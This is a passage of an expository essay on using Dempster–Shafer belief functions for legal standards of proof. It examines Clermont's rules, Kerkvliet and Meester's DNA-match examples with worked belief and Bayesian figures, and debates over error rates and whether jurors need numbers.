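The distinction between unsupported and ruled out creates a problem for Clermont's criminal standard. He requires the belief in guilt to exceed 0.5, and he takes "no reasonable doubt" to mean that no reasonable person could hold a belief in innocence above zero. He concludes that the prosecutor must show that there is no reasonable possibility of innocence. But if the belief in guilt is 0.6 and the belief in innocence is zero, innocence still has a plausibility of 0.4. Clermont adds that no great uncommitted belief may remain, and it is mainly this condition that keeps the plausibility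 of innocence low. It would be simpler to require a plausibility of innocence close to zero.

### A DNA match

*Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions* (Kerkvliet and Meester, 2015) describes a Dutch case about a traffic accident in which one of the two people in a car must have been driving, but nobody knew which. Kerkvliet and Meester assign a belief of zero, instead of a probability of 0.5, to each person having been the driver, since courts try individuals and nothing pointed to either one. They reject Dempster's rule for combining evidence and use only Dempster conditioning.

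*Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015), their companion paper, works out a simple case. One of two people, A and B, has committed a crime, and nobody has any evidence about which. The culprit's DNA has a profile that each person has with probability p, independently of the other. A test then shows that A has it too. Before the test there are three cases:

| Who has the profile | Mass | What follows if A and the culprit both have it |
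|---|---|---|
| A does not | 1 − p | contradiction |
| A and B both do | p² | either could be guilty |
| A does and B does not | p(1 − p) | A is guilty |

Dempster conditioning discards the first row. The other two masses add up to p, so the belief that A is guilty is

p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p.

A Bayesian who gave each person a prior probability of 1/2 would get 1/(1 + p). If p is 0.01, the two results are almost identical, at 0.9900 and 0.9901.

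They differ more in a larger population. Suppose the culprit is one of N + 1 people on an island, and the police test one of them at random and find a match. The belief in that person's guilt is (1 − p)ᴺ, the chance that none of the other N people has the profile. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian probability is 1/(1 + Np). For p = 0.01, the results are:

| Other inhabitants | Belief in guilt | Belief in innocence | Bayesian probability of guilt |
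|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.33 |

The belief in innocence is zero in every row because the suspect matches and so belongs to every remaining focal set.

The result also depends on how the police found the suspect. If they tested people in random order until one matched, the belief in guilt is the chance that exactly one inhabitant has the profile, given that at least one does. With 200 other inhabitants, the belief is 0.31 instead of 0.13.

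Kerkvliet and Meester accept that their numbers are less impressive than the Bayesian ones, but consider them better founded and harder for the defence to challenge. Jurors could still misread them. A juror who took 0.13 for the probability of guilt would conclude that the suspect is probably innocent, although the belief in innocence is zero.

The statisticians Stephen Fienberg and Mark Schervish objected in 1986 that a theory is inadequate for courts if it can give zero belief to both a proposition and its negation, because a court has to decide. Kerkvliet and Meester reply that this confuses believing with deciding. They argue that if neither guilt nor innocence has any support, the court can and should decide not to convict.

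### What comparing small beliefs does to the rate of error

Clermont's rule lets a plaintiff win with very little support if the defendant has less. He argues that the rule still keeps the harm from wrong verdicts low. If the beliefs for and against a claim are 0.5 and 0.2, he sets aside the uncommitted 0.3 and rescales the rest to 0.71 and 0.29. He treats 0.71 as the probability that the defendant is liable. On that assumption, a verdict for the plaintiff would be wrong in 29% of such cases and a verdict for the defendant in 71%.

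The rescaling divides the uncommitted belief in the same proportion as the committed belief, which the evidence does not justify. In the island example with 200 other inhabitants, the beliefs in guilt and innocence are 0.13 and 0, and rescaling turns them into 1 and 0. If someone sued the suspect, Clermont's rule would favour the plaintiff, and his calculation would predict no errors. But if there were many such islands, and every inhabitant was equally likely to be the culprit, two thirds of those verdicts would be wrong.

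Clermont could reply that courts do not normally let a case rest on statistics alone. He cites a case about an exploding tyre, in which the court remarked that a 75 to 80% chance that the defendant had made the tyre was not enough to go to a jury. This rule might keep the island case out of court, but then the rule, rather than the comparison of beliefs, would prevent the error. Weak testimony can also produce small beliefs, and a rule about statistics does not cover it.

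Choquet expected utility provides a better argument for Clermont's rule. If a correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a verdict for the plaintiff has the value Bel(S) and a verdict for the defendant has the value Bel(not S). If beliefs are interpreted as lower bounds on frequencies, choosing the verdict with the higher value minimizes the worst-case error rate. But this is a weak safeguard when beliefs are small. On the island, a finding of guilt could be wrong up to 87% of the time and a finding of innocence up to 100%. A verdict for the plaintiff is guaranteed to be right more often than wrong only if Bel(S) is above 0.5. On Shafer's own reading, beliefs are not bounds on frequencies, so they guarantee nothing about error rates.

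Small beliefs cause a further problem when a claim has several elements. In another of Clermont's examples, an injured woman called Katie sues Tom and must prove four things:

| Element | Belief | Belief in its negation |
|---|---|---|
| Tom was the person responsible | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| He was at fault | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| His actions caused the injury | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Katie was injured | 0.85 | 0.05 |

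Katie wins on every element. For the claim as a whole, Clermont compares the lowest belief in any element, 0.35, with the highest belief in a negation, 0.25, so she wins again. But a belief function with these values can assign at most 0.35 to all four elements together, and must assign at least 0.25 to the proposition that one or more of them is false.

If the elements were independent, Kerkvliet and Meester's definition of independence would require multiplying the beliefs. The belief in the whole claim would be 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 ≈ 0.10, and the belief that at least one element is false would be 1 − 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.52, so Katie would lose. Clermont rejects multiplication because he thinks it works only for additive probabilities, but Kerkvliet and Meester's definition applies it to non-additive beliefs. The elements of a real claim are seldom independent, so 0.10 may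 not be the right figure. Clermont's stronger defence is that the law requires jurors to consider each element separately.

### Whether courts need the numbers

Kerkvliet and Meester doubt that all evidence can be expressed in numbers, and they admit that their theory does not solve the problem of measuring how strongly evidence supports a proposition. Clermont cites the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who warned in 1971 that courts using mathematics could combine numerical evidence badly with evidence that nobody can quantify, and that mathematics could make trials less humane.

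Clermont answers that jurors need no numbers. They only have to ask whether they believe a claim more than they disbelieve it, and people are better at comparing two things than at placing one on a scale. In the "relative plausibility" theory of Ronald Allen and others, which uses "plausibility" in its everyday sense, jurors also make a comparison, choosing the more plausible of the plaintiff's and defendant's stories. Clermont objects that this pressures defendants to offer a story, although the law allows them to say nothing.

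Without numbers, however, little of Dempster–Shafer theory remains. Jurors could still distinguish a lack of belief from disbelief, but they would not need mass functions for that. A bare comparison also treats beliefs of 0.02 and 0.01 the same as beliefs of 0.6 and 0.3, although the risk of error may be very different.

Numbers are most useful when an expert already has them, as with the frequency of a DNA profile. Even then, the expert can avoid the dispute over what belief means. On the island with 200 other inhabitants, the expert could tell the court there is a 13% chance that nobody else has the profile.
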